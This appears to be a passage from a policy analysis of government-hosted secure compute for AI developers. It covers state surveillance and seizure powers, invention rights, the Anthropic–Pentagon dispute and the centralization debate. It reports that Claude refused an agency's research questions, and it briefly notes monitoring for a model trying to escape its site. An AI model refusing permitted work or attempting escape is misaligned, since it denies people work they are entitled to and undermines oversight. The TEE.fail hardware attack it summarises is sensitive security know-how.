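Many small chip companies avoid the cost of a factory by paying a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, to make the chips they design. This is a closer precedent for hosting. Irwin and Klenow's sample included 10 such companies, and Flamm and Wang added 19 more when they extended it to 1998. Each of these companies hands a complete design to an outsider, who could in principle copy it. TSMC, the foundry that became the largest, opened in 1987 with nearly half of its starting capital from Taiwan's government, and it reassured customers by not selling chips of its own. This shows that small companies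 will trust a state-backed host with their secrets if it has a strong commercial reason not to misuse them. But foundries did not promise to keep out foreign intelligence services, and a thief needs a factory to use stolen chip designs but only rented chips to use stolen weights.

None of the SEMATECH studies measured security, and their methods would not work well on a secure site. A fall in research spending could mean that members had become more efficient or that they did less research. A tenant that spent less on security after moving in might be saving money or leaving its own offices less protected. Five tenants would also produce only 25 yearly observations in five years, which is far too few. Irwin and Klenow had 689 yearly observations of companies, and their result still depended on how much weight they gave to the large ones. A host could learn more by having the same team of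 testers attack each developer before it moved in and again a year later.

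## What a government host can see and take, and whether that keeps developers away

A government host might watch how tenants use the machines, read their data and weights, claim rights in what they invent, or use legal force to take control of a model. A chip foundry that copied a customer's design would soon lose its other customers, but a government doesn't depend on its tenants' rent to the same degree, and it also has police, courts and intelligence agencies. The law treats these four actions differently, and a state can take some of them even when the model is in a private data center.

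### Seeing how tenants use the machines

Every operator knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes compute providers useful to regulators. They propose that providers protect customers' models, keep records of usage, verify customers' claims about their work, and cut off those who break the rules.

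Heim and colleagues think that billing data and basic technical readings are probably enough to distinguish a training run from the use of a finished model, and to estimate its size. Suppose a host assigns a tenant 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 60 days. If the chips run at a third of their peak speed, they perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, so the host would know, without opening any of the tenant's files, that the tenant had probably crossed that threshold.

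The host could not tell from usage records which data the tenant used or whether it ran a particular safety test. According to Heim and colleagues, checking such details now requires access to the customer's code and data. They hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove these details without revealing anything else.

Governments already seek usage records from private providers. A 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked it in 2025. In November 2026 the department issued an interim rule about Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through overseas data centers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

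A private provider can ask for a court order before it hands over records, or challenge the demand. At a state-hosted site, the record keeper and the regulator belong to the same government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to a similar overlap in the June 2026 executive order on AI security, under which NSA's director both sets the secret standard for "covered frontier models" and decides which models meet it. The article proposes that independent, federally funded research centers do the assessments. A state host could likewise give its usage records to an outside body that released them only under a legal order.

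### Reading data and weights

An administrator of an ordinary computer can read most of what customers store on it. Commercial cloud contracts usually promise that the provider will look at customers' data only when necessary to run the service or obey the law. Federal computers have different privacy rules. People who log in to NERSC, the Energy Department's computing center in Berkeley, see a notice that they have no expectation of privacy. Officials may copy and inspect any file on the system and share it with other agencies, including foreign ones.

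The clearest power a government gains by hosting is easier access to customers' files. Investigators normally need a warrant to read a customer's files in a private American cloud, but on a federal machine whose users have agreed to monitoring, they may need nothing beyond that agreement.

A federal host must also answer Freedom of Information Act requests, including those from journalists and competitors. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, so a host could refuse to release weights. It would find it harder to withhold the size of a free award or the recipient's name.

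A host could promise in its contracts to behave like a commercial cloud. But a contract with the Energy Department would not necessarily restrain the FBI, so a firm promise would require a law covering every agency.

### Rights in what tenants invent

The government's claim to inventions depends mainly on who paid for the work, not on where the computer is. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, in the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, covers research that the federal government funds "in whole or in part". A small firm may keep title to inventions it makes in that research, but the government gets a free, permanent license to use them anywhere in the world or have contractors do so on its behalf.

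The license matters less than it seems, because another statute already lets the government use any patented invention without permission and leaves the owner to sue for compensation. Bayh-Dole may be a bigger problem for the firm because of the duties it imposes. The firm must report each invention to the funding agency, decide within about two years whether to keep title, and then apply for a patent. If it fails to do any of these, the government may take title. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, so a developer that wanted to keep a training method secret might have to choose between publishing it and losing ownership.

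Bayh-Dole covers only inventions that could be patented or receive similar protection. Model weights are lists of numbers, so they probably fall outside it. Standard federal grant terms go further by giving agencies the right to obtain and use data produced under an award, and a government lawyer could argue that weights are data.

The Bayh-Dole Act does not cover a privately funded invention that a firm both conceived and first made work outside the government project. If a developer has the idea outside the project but first gets it to work on funded government compute, the government's license applies. A startup could therefore protect itself fairly cheaply by testing a new method at small scale on rented chips, and keeping dated records, before it starts using government compute.

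A tenant that pays the full cost of its computing has a good argument that the government funded nothing. A subsidized tenant's position is less certain, because the act refers to agreements for research work and does not mention discounted rent. So the subsidy that makes hosting affordable for a small developer could give the state a claim on the developer's inventions, unless the contract or a new law rules that out.

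Title 15 of the U.S. Code sets separate rules for cooperative research agreements. Under them, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment or computing to a joint project, but not money. The company owns inventions its own employees make alone, normally in exchange for giving the government a license to use them for government purposes. If laboratory staff help make an invention and the company gets exclusive rights, the government can require the company to license it to others in exceptional circumstances, such as an unmet health or safety need.

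For a developer with secrets, this route looks better than a grant. The statute does not itself require the company to file patents, and it forbids the laboratory to disclose the company's trade secrets. The laboratory can also keep new results confidential for up to five years, or up to 30 with its agency's approval. But a laboratory engineer who helps fix a training run might become a co-inventor, so companies would have reason to keep laboratory staff away from their methods.

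### Orders, secrecy and seizure

American authorities can serve a warrant or subpoena on a developer wherever its model is hosted, and courts can forbid a cloud provider to tell a customer about such a demand. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also applies regardless of the host, and it lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other work and collect information from industry. In January 2024, the Biden administration used it to make AI companies report their safety test results (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

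The Defense Production Act came up again in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military use of its models (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). Courts have not decided whether the act could force a company to supply a model on terms it rejects. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have stretched the definition of national defense until the act became a general tool for intervening in the economy.

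The government used other powers against Anthropic, none of which required it to hold the company's model weights. On February 27, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defense secretary announced that he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company sued and won a permanent block on one major designation, which a court found violated the Constitution and required procedures. An appeals court let another designation stand, so the Defense Department can still remove Anthropic's products from its systems. In June, the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models, then lifted them 18 days later.

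Patent applicants also risk being ordered to keep their inventions secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can issue such an order if publishing the invention would harm national security, and thousands of these orders are in force. A developer can normally avoid them by never filing a patent application, unless Bayh-Dole requires it to file.

Hosting could affect classification, though less than developers might fear. The government can classify only information it owns, produces or controls, and the executive order on classification defines control narrowly, as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information. A tenant's weights originate with the tenant, so keeping them in a federal building is weak grounds for classifying them. If the developer trained its model on secret data, as the Pentagon has discussed with AI companies, the weights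 would probably be classified and the developer could not sell them. The Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for nuclear weapons design, which it restricts even when a private company works it out independently.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A government host already has the machines, so it could take a developer's weights first and argue about payment afterwards. A private cloud provider would at least have a chance to go to court before giving the government access.

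### The rules in the EU and the UK

Under a 2021 regulation, EuroHPC JU offers free computing time mainly for publicly funded research and expects users to share what they learn. Companies doing commercial work normally pay market prices, though the AI Factories have since opened free time to startups. The closest EU equivalent to Bayh-Dole is in the terms of EU research grants. Recipients own their results, but EU institutions may use them without charge for making policy, and the funder can object to transfers of results to companies in certain countries outside the EU. The US government's license under Bayh-Dole is broader because it covers any government use, including military use.

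The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. This applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it keeps the weights. National governments keep control of criminal investigations and national security, so a tenant of the JUPITER supercomputer would be subject to German law as well as to EuroHPC JU's terms.

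British research funders generally leave inventions with the organization that made them. But government departments can use patented inventions without the owner's consent for "the services of the Crown" if they pay compensation, and the patent office can stop an applicant from publishing. Ministers can also block the sale or licensing of sensitive technology, as they did in 2022 when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision-sensor design to a Chinese company. In an emergency, the government can requisition property under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, with or without compensation.

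These British powers apply to a startup on its own servers as much as to one on Isambard-AI. The table shows which powers hosting adds or strengthens, mainly in the United States.

| Power | Without state hosting | With state hosting |
|---|---|---|
| See usage records | Through reporting rules or a legal order | The state has them already |
| Read stored files | Normally needs a warrant | Tenants may have agreed to monitoring |
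| License inventions | Only if the government funded the work | Free or cheap compute might count as funding |
| Use the Defense Production Act or export controls | Yes | Little change |
| Impose patent secrecy | On patent applicants | Little change |
| Classify the weights | Only if the state owns, produces or controls them | Stronger case if the tenant uses state data |
| Seize the weights | Must first get them from the developer or its provider | The state has the machines |
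| Cut off computing | Must put pressure on a private provider | Immediate |

### How far encryption can blind the host

A tenant can reduce some of these powers with confidential computing, in which it gives the key to its weights only to chips that it has checked. If this works, the site's administrators can't read the weights, and officials who want them must ask the developer, who can challenge the demand in court. This protection varies by country. British authorities, for example, can order people to hand over encryption keys and to keep the order secret.

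Confidential computing is weakest against someone with physical access to the machines, which a government host has. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to recover the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove their identity. An operator with those keys could fake the proof and run a tenant's job without protection. The researchers showed that the attack also undermines the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

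The proof also depends on keys that the manufacturer controls. A government with legal power over Intel, AMD or Nvidia might obtain a false signature, though there is no public evidence that any has. A state could also alter chips before they reach the site. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed NSA staff opening network equipment in transit to install surveillance tools.

Outside attestation would make it harder for the host to take a tenant's weights. Tenants could choose an independent inspector to check the chips before installation, seal the racks and hold part of each decryption key, so that neither the host nor the manufacturer could unlock the weights alone. An inspector from another country would be the most independent, but an SL5 site would be reluctant to admit one, and any inspector with access would be another person a spy could recruit.

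A host also needs to see some of a tenant's work to protect the site. Thiergart and colleagues require code to pass testing before it runs beside the weights, and if the host does the testing, its staff can read the code. A cap on outgoing data works on encrypted traffic because the hardware only counts bits, but checking whether a model is trying to escape is harder when the host cannot see what the model is doing. Tenants could pay an independent body to review code and monitor models, but that would add to their residual costs.

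Encryption cannot stop a host from switching off the chips or refusing to return a drive. An encrypted backup outside the site, with its key stored elsewhere, would prevent the loss of the model and be of little use to a thief unless the key leaked too. The host would have to agree in advance to let the backup drive leave a secure site.

With present hardware, confidential computing can probably stop a curious administrator or a neighboring tenant, but not a state determined to read the weights and willing to break its promises. Tenants would still depend on the law and on the host's wish to attract other developers.

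### What cloud customers did after 2013

In June 2013, Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA was collecting data from American internet companies. The next month, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed its members and others about the leaks. Of 207 respondents outside the US, 56 percent said they were less likely to use an American cloud provider, and 10 percent said they had canceled a project with one. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American providers would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years, based on the assumption that they would lose 10 to 20 percent of the foreign market.

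The market for American cloud services didn't visibly shrink after the Snowden leaks. Amazon's cloud sales grew from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $7.9 billion in 2015. They might have grown faster without the leaks, and the figures combine American and foreign customers, so they could hide some foreign departures. But the growth is hard to reconcile with a survey in which more than half of foreign respondents were turning away from American clouds.

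Microsoft later sold something close to a blinded host. A Deutsche Telekom subsidiary controlled access to customers' data in Microsoft's German cloud, so Microsoft could not hand the data to American authorities on its own. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and got new features later. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the service in 2018, about three years after announcing it. Customers evidently valued the protection less than price and features.

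Most of those customers were storing business records, which are rarely worth as much to a foreign government as a frontier model. They were also choosing between private companies that a government might order to hand over data. A developer at a state-hosted site would be dealing with the government itself, so the fear of government access could be stronger.

### The models that developers gave to the government

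Leading AI developers have let the US government examine some of their most sensitive models. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 deals, so all five leading American labs now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

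CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. NIST says that developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which may answer requests that the public versions refuse. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. These developers do not seem to refuse government access on principle.

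Letting the government test a model is a much smaller commitment than moving it into a government building. Evaluators can do a lot by sending questions and reading answers, and NIST doesn't say that CAISI receives the weights. The developer can end the test and keep everything else private, including its code and training data. The presence of OpenAI's o3 weights on the Venado supercomputer is better evidence of trust in a state host, but o3 was already finished and on sale. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) also mentions CAISI's work with OpenMined, which builds privacy software, on evaluating models while keeping data confidential. This work suggests that developers don't want to show evaluators everything.

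It is also unclear how freely the labs agreed. Tom's Hardware notes that the deals came a day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory reviews. The order that followed in June made reviews voluntary, and the White House text states that nothing in the section on reviews authorizes mandatory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the substantial government machinery it creates. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) goes further, calling the result a de facto licensing system.

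Outsiders cannot check how well the system protects developers. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner wrote. CAISI also has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware. A small developer would have to accept protections it couldn't read, offered by an office that a later administration could close.

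Anthropic's behavior suggests that developers care about more than who can see their models. It kept its agreement with CAISI during its dispute with the Pentagon. Harris and Cho report that it objected to the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. If other developers think similarly, a host's promise not to use tenants' models without consent could matter more to them than a promise not to inspect the models. But this is one company in an unusual dispute, and its commercial customers might also have influenced its decision. Harris and Cho note a surge in public use of Claude, caution among government contractors, and worries that the government's actions could discourage American AI development.

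### Whether smaller and foreign-owned developers would judge differently

The five labs with CAISI agreements are large, and most of them sell to the government. Anthropic and three other companies signed defense contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each. The labs have lawyers to negotiate terms and other products to sell if one model leaks, while a startup may have only one valuable model and no government sales to protect. Some firms with secrets probably stayed away from Oak Ridge's Titan supercomputer, though it isn't known whether they feared the government or had easier alternatives.

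A startup's decision would also depend on its alternatives. Suppose the $1 billion developer from the earlier cost example values its model at $5 billion. If the only other isolated site were a private one shared by five tenants, free state hosting would save the developer $200 million a year. It should accept unless hosting adds more than 4 percentage points to the yearly chance that the state destroys the model's commercial value. If an ordinary commercial cloud offered equal protection, the saving would be only $20 million, and an added risk of more than 0.4 points would outweigh it. Fear of the host is therefore most likely to keep developers away at the lower security levels, where they have less need of government hosting.

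Being small can also help, since laboratory directors must give special consideration to small firms, and to groups that include them, under the law on cooperative research. A startup's investors might be harder to satisfy, because a buyer of the company would want to know which methods the government can use and whether the startup missed a deadline that put its title to an invention at risk.

Foreign-owned developers have stronger reasons to avoid an American host. Under Bayh-Dole, a funding agreement can deny a firm title to inventions made under it if the firm has no place of business in the US or is controlled by a foreign government. It can also deny title to any firm if an intelligence authority decides that this is necessary to protect its own activities, which could matter at an SL5 site where intelligence agencies handle counterintelligence. In cooperative research, laboratories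 must give preference to businesses in the US that agree to manufacture there, and must consider whether a foreign-controlled partner's home government gives American organizations similar access.

American developers might be just as wary of a foreign host. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and says it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The companies may trust their own government more, or Washington may have discouraged them from submitting models. Conner's unanswered questions about the secret framework include whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a British or European host could be unable to take in an American startup's most capable model, even with excellent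 security and strong legal promises.

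## State control over who gets in, and the risks of one central site

Even if the government never opened a tenant's files, hosting would give it a lot of power over the tenant, because it would decide who gets a place, who goes first, what they pay and when they must leave. Any landlord makes these decisions, but a tenant of a secure site may have nowhere else to go, and the government also buys AI, regulates it and fights AI developers in court.

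### Power over access

Existing programs differ in how much discretion they give officials over admission. Reviewers for the Energy Department's open supercomputers judge the proposed work, while classified clouds admit only sponsored companies. A secure AI site would probably work more like the classified clouds, since officials would have to decide which models are dangerous enough to need it. The US government already keeps its test for "covered frontier models" secret. A startup rejected under a secret test could not tell whether it had failed the test or been turned away because it had displeased an official.

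A host can admit everyone and still favor some tenants by giving them chips sooner. This is harder to challenge than a refusal, because a firm at the back of the queue might wait for months without receiving a decision it could appeal.

The host also has power over the price. In the earlier cost example, each of five tenants paid $200 million a year toward the shared site, compared with $1 billion for a site of its own. The host could raise the charge almost fivefold before building alone became cheaper, although a small developer would run out of money or settle for weaker security long before then. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side makes commitments that are worth little elsewhere and the other side can then change the terms. If a second site offered the same protection for $200 million, the first could raise its price only by about the cost of moving.

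A government could demand something other than money, such as early access to a model or an end to the developer's limits on military use.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest real case involves a supplier, Anthropic, which sold its Claude models to the Defense Department. The department wanted the models for "all lawful uses". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that talks broke down over Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 3, 2026, four days after announcing the decision. The designation lets the government stop buying Anthropic's products and stop its contractors from using them.

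Hegseth relied on two statutes. Anthropic challenged each in a different court and got opposite results on the same facts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court and date | Federal district court in Northern California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, September 25, by 2 votes to 1 |
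| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No, Anthropic had refused a contract term |
| Result | Permanent block | Designation stands |

Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that the California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The appeals court did not reject that judge's reading of Title 10, but found that the 2018 act defines risk more broadly, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The court also found that the department had skipped steps the act requires before an exclusion, but judged the error harmless.

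Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. The court asked only whether that concern was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favor because national security was at stake. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 act also required a malicious motive.

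The Pentagon's worry is serious, and any customer may prefer a supplier that sets fewer conditions, but an ordinary customer can only stop buying. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may turn a power traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers into one used against domestic companies whose terms conflict with the government's needs. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 17 former national security officials argue that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. A Trump-aligned think tank has backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

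Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have made a decision public by early December. Contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq.

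### What it would mean for a tenant

Anthropic lost government business but kept its weights, compute and other customers, so it could continue to train models while it sued. A developer housed at a government site would, in the same dispute, have its weights and chips in a building the government controls.

Anthropic waited 177 days after the formal determination for its first final court victory. At the pace of algorithmic progress described earlier, finishing a model that much later is about as bad as wasting 40 percent of its compute. A startup with one model would probably accept the government's terms long before a court ruled.

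The 2018 act covers what the government buys, so it probably would not apply to a company that only rents space. But a host might not need such a law to remove a tenant, because a contract clause could be enough. The Commerce Department ended a chip research award in 2025 under a clause allowing termination "for convenience". The Constitution would still bar a host from expelling a tenant for its public statements. However, the D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon had acted over a refused contract term, and a host could likewise claim that it expelled a tenant for refusing a lease term.

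The danger is greatest when the government wants a developer's models on terms the developer rejects, and smaller for a startup whose models have no military use. One dispute under one administration is too little evidence to tell how often such disputes would happen, but a single expulsion would be enough to make other tenants more compliant.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. It coordinates federal AI policy, so it would probably influence the rules of any state-hosted site. It is separate from the Justice Department's similarly named task force. Days earlier, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead,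 project optimism and police yourselves."

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. It adopted its charter on October 15, so the report is due in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. A defense undersecretary is building a system for labs to warn the government of breaches and other problems. The Force's leaders have told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

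Scott Kupor, a vice chair, has suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check the results and enforce the rules, according to MeriTalk. On December 3 the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Anthropic attended the meeting, although the Pentagon still classed it as a supply-chain risk.

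The administration has also considered a self-regulatory body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and which oversees them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) says that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar standards body for AI in July 2026. Days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was weighing an independent regulator with industry input. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says that Clayton "may permit" industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, from 2017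 to 2020.

No such body appears to have existed at the end of 2026, and the Force has not publicly proposed hosting compute for anyone.

### How the largest developers could shape the scheme

An industry body would have advantages because its members understand the technology, can fund the body and can update standards faster than Congress. But the firms most likely to found it are the six signatories or companies like them, and smaller developers would have to follow the standards those firms wrote. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA reserves three board seats for small firms, as many as for large ones, and an AI body could copy that rule.

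Technology leaders have already influenced the timing of federal AI policy. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House canceled the signing of an executive order in late May 2026 after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump signed a nearly identical order in June, so the pressure seems to have delayed the policy by only a few weeks. The review framework that followed remains secret, so it is impossible to tell whether companies also shaped it.

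A large developer would have influence over a shared site even without lobbying. If the $40 billion developer joined five small ones and the host charged by compute used, it would pay 89 percent of the site's security bill. If it then left, each small tenant's bill would rise from about $22 million to $200 million. The host would therefore be under pressure to accommodate the large tenant's requests, whether for the best halls, first use of new chips or technical standards that suited its own software.

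Large developers might instead oppose the site because it would subsidize their competitors. Or they might support strict security rules that they already meet, while lobbying against funding the site that would let smaller firms meet them, which seems the worst outcome for those firms. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that governments should avoid any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. A security mandate without affordable hosting would fit that description.

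### One project or several

A state-hosted site also raises the larger question of whether Western countries should build the most advanced AI in a single project. Haydn Belfield, a British researcher, proposed in 2025 that the US and its allies carry out frontier training runs together in a public-private partnership. He argues that this could be safer, more secure, more legitimate and less open to misuse than development led by big technology companies or a single state. Hadshar and Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, find it very unclear whether centralizing would help, but their best guess is that it would do harm, mainly by concentrating power.

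Convergence Analysis, another research group, doubts that a single project will happen. In a 2024 essay on "soft nationalization", it argues that a government takeover is legally, politically and practically unlikely, and that Washington will gradually gain control of the labs by combining many smaller policy tools. Events since then fit this quite well, as in 2026 the US government used procurement bans, export controls, model reviews and a voluntary accord without taking over a leading lab.

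Supporters of a single project argue first that it is more secure, because spies have fewer targets and the state can concentrate its best guards and intelligence there. Opponents reply that a single project, like a shared site, is a more attractive target. A government could instead secure several projects, although it would have to pay the fixed costs for each one.

Supporters also expect less racing, since Western firms would no longer compete with one another and could use their lead over China to take more care. Armstrong and colleagues' model, which favors mergers, supports this expectation. However, China's reaction is uncertain, and a national project might face as much pressure to stay ahead of China as companies now face to stay ahead of one another.

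The strongest argument against centralizing is that it could concentrate power. Whoever controlled the only advanced AI project would face no rival with comparable systems, and courts, legislatures and other companies might not be able to restrain them. Belfield's partnership would partly address this, since allied governments could check one another. But they would need a real veto, which would be hard to enforce if the chips were in the United States and under American guard.

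The two sides also disagree about whether one project or several would handle mistakes better. A single project can make a bad decision about safety methods with nobody outside in a position to notice, while several projects can compare results. But if one accident could be catastrophic for everyone, each extra project adds another chance of it. Several projects therefore look better than one only if mistakes are mostly recoverable.

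Hosting many developers on one site concentrates them in a facility that one government controls, as a single project would. But the tenants remain separate companies, so they still race each other and can still try different safety methods. Sharing a site would also make it much easier for officials to merge them later, because the models, the chips and much of the staff would already be in one place.

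This worry is less serious if only smaller developers move in, because the leading companies would keep most of the industry's computing and its best models elsewhere. The state would then control only a small part of frontier AI, and the tenants would bear most of the risk. If the leading companies moved in too, small tenants would pay less, but the site would be more dangerous for everyone else.

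### Safeguards

Congress could write the admission criteria into law. The Anthropic rulings are a good test of how much this would help, because the Pentagon acted under statutes that already set criteria and required procedures. The protection from the criteria depended on their wording, since "adversary" gave Anthropic a defense that "any person" did not. The required procedures offered little protection once a court could call their omission harmless.

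A law for a state host would therefore need a short, closed list of reasons for refusing or expelling a tenant. It should also void any decision in which the host skipped a required step, and let the tenant keep working until a court rules. A broad reason such as "national security risk" would give tenants almost no protection. Narrow rules could make it harder to act against a real spy, but the host could suspend an individual's access at once without evicting the company.

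Independent allocation would take the choice of tenants away from the departments that buy AI. A panel could rank proposals, much as scientists do for the national laboratories, but most people qualified to judge a frontier developer's plans have worked for its competitors. A statute also cannot guarantee a panel's independence. President Trump has dismissed members of several independent commissions since 2025. A lottery among applicants that met the legal criteria would give officials and rivals much less influence over the choice. It would sometimes give space to a developer that made poor use of it, but it would probably still be worthwhile when demand exceeds supply.

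Several sites would let tenants switch and would limit the damage from a single breach, but they would raise each tenant's costs. In the earlier example, one site would cost each of the ten small tenants $100 million a year, and two sites would cost each of them $200 million. With only five tenants, split three and two, the annual cost would be $333 million each at one site and $500 million each at the other. There may be too few customers to support competing secure sites.

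Two sites also give developers less choice than they seem to if the same government runs both. When the dispute with Anthropic broke out, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Private operators that met public security conditions would be a better check, because they could refuse an informal request and contest a formal one. A site in an allied country would be under a different government, but American export rules might prevent a US developer from using it.

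A tenant's right to leave with its weights is hard to carry out because a secure site is designed to keep weights from leaving. The cap on outgoing data would make sending them over the network far too slow, so the host would have to release an encrypted drive. The contract should set a deadline of a few days and specify who carries the drive and who checks it. The parties should rehearse the procedure before the tenant moves its only copy of the weights to the site.

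The government would most want to stop the most dangerous models from leaving, sometimes with good reason, so an absolute right to leave is unrealistic. A workable version would let a developer move to any site with an equal security rating, require the government to get a judge's approval for tighter restrictions, and make it pay if it kept the weights. The developer could not use this right if no other site had an equal rating.

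An end date would force Congress to decide again whether the site is worth its cost and whether officials have abused their position. Without one, arrangements made in an emergency tend to last. But Congress can also let a law lapse by accident, as it did in 2025 with the law protecting companies that share cyber threat data. If the site's authority lapsed the same way, training runs could not wait for Congress to renew it. The end date should therefore apply to new admissions and to any special powers over tenants, while existing tenants keep their space long enough to finish their runs and move out.
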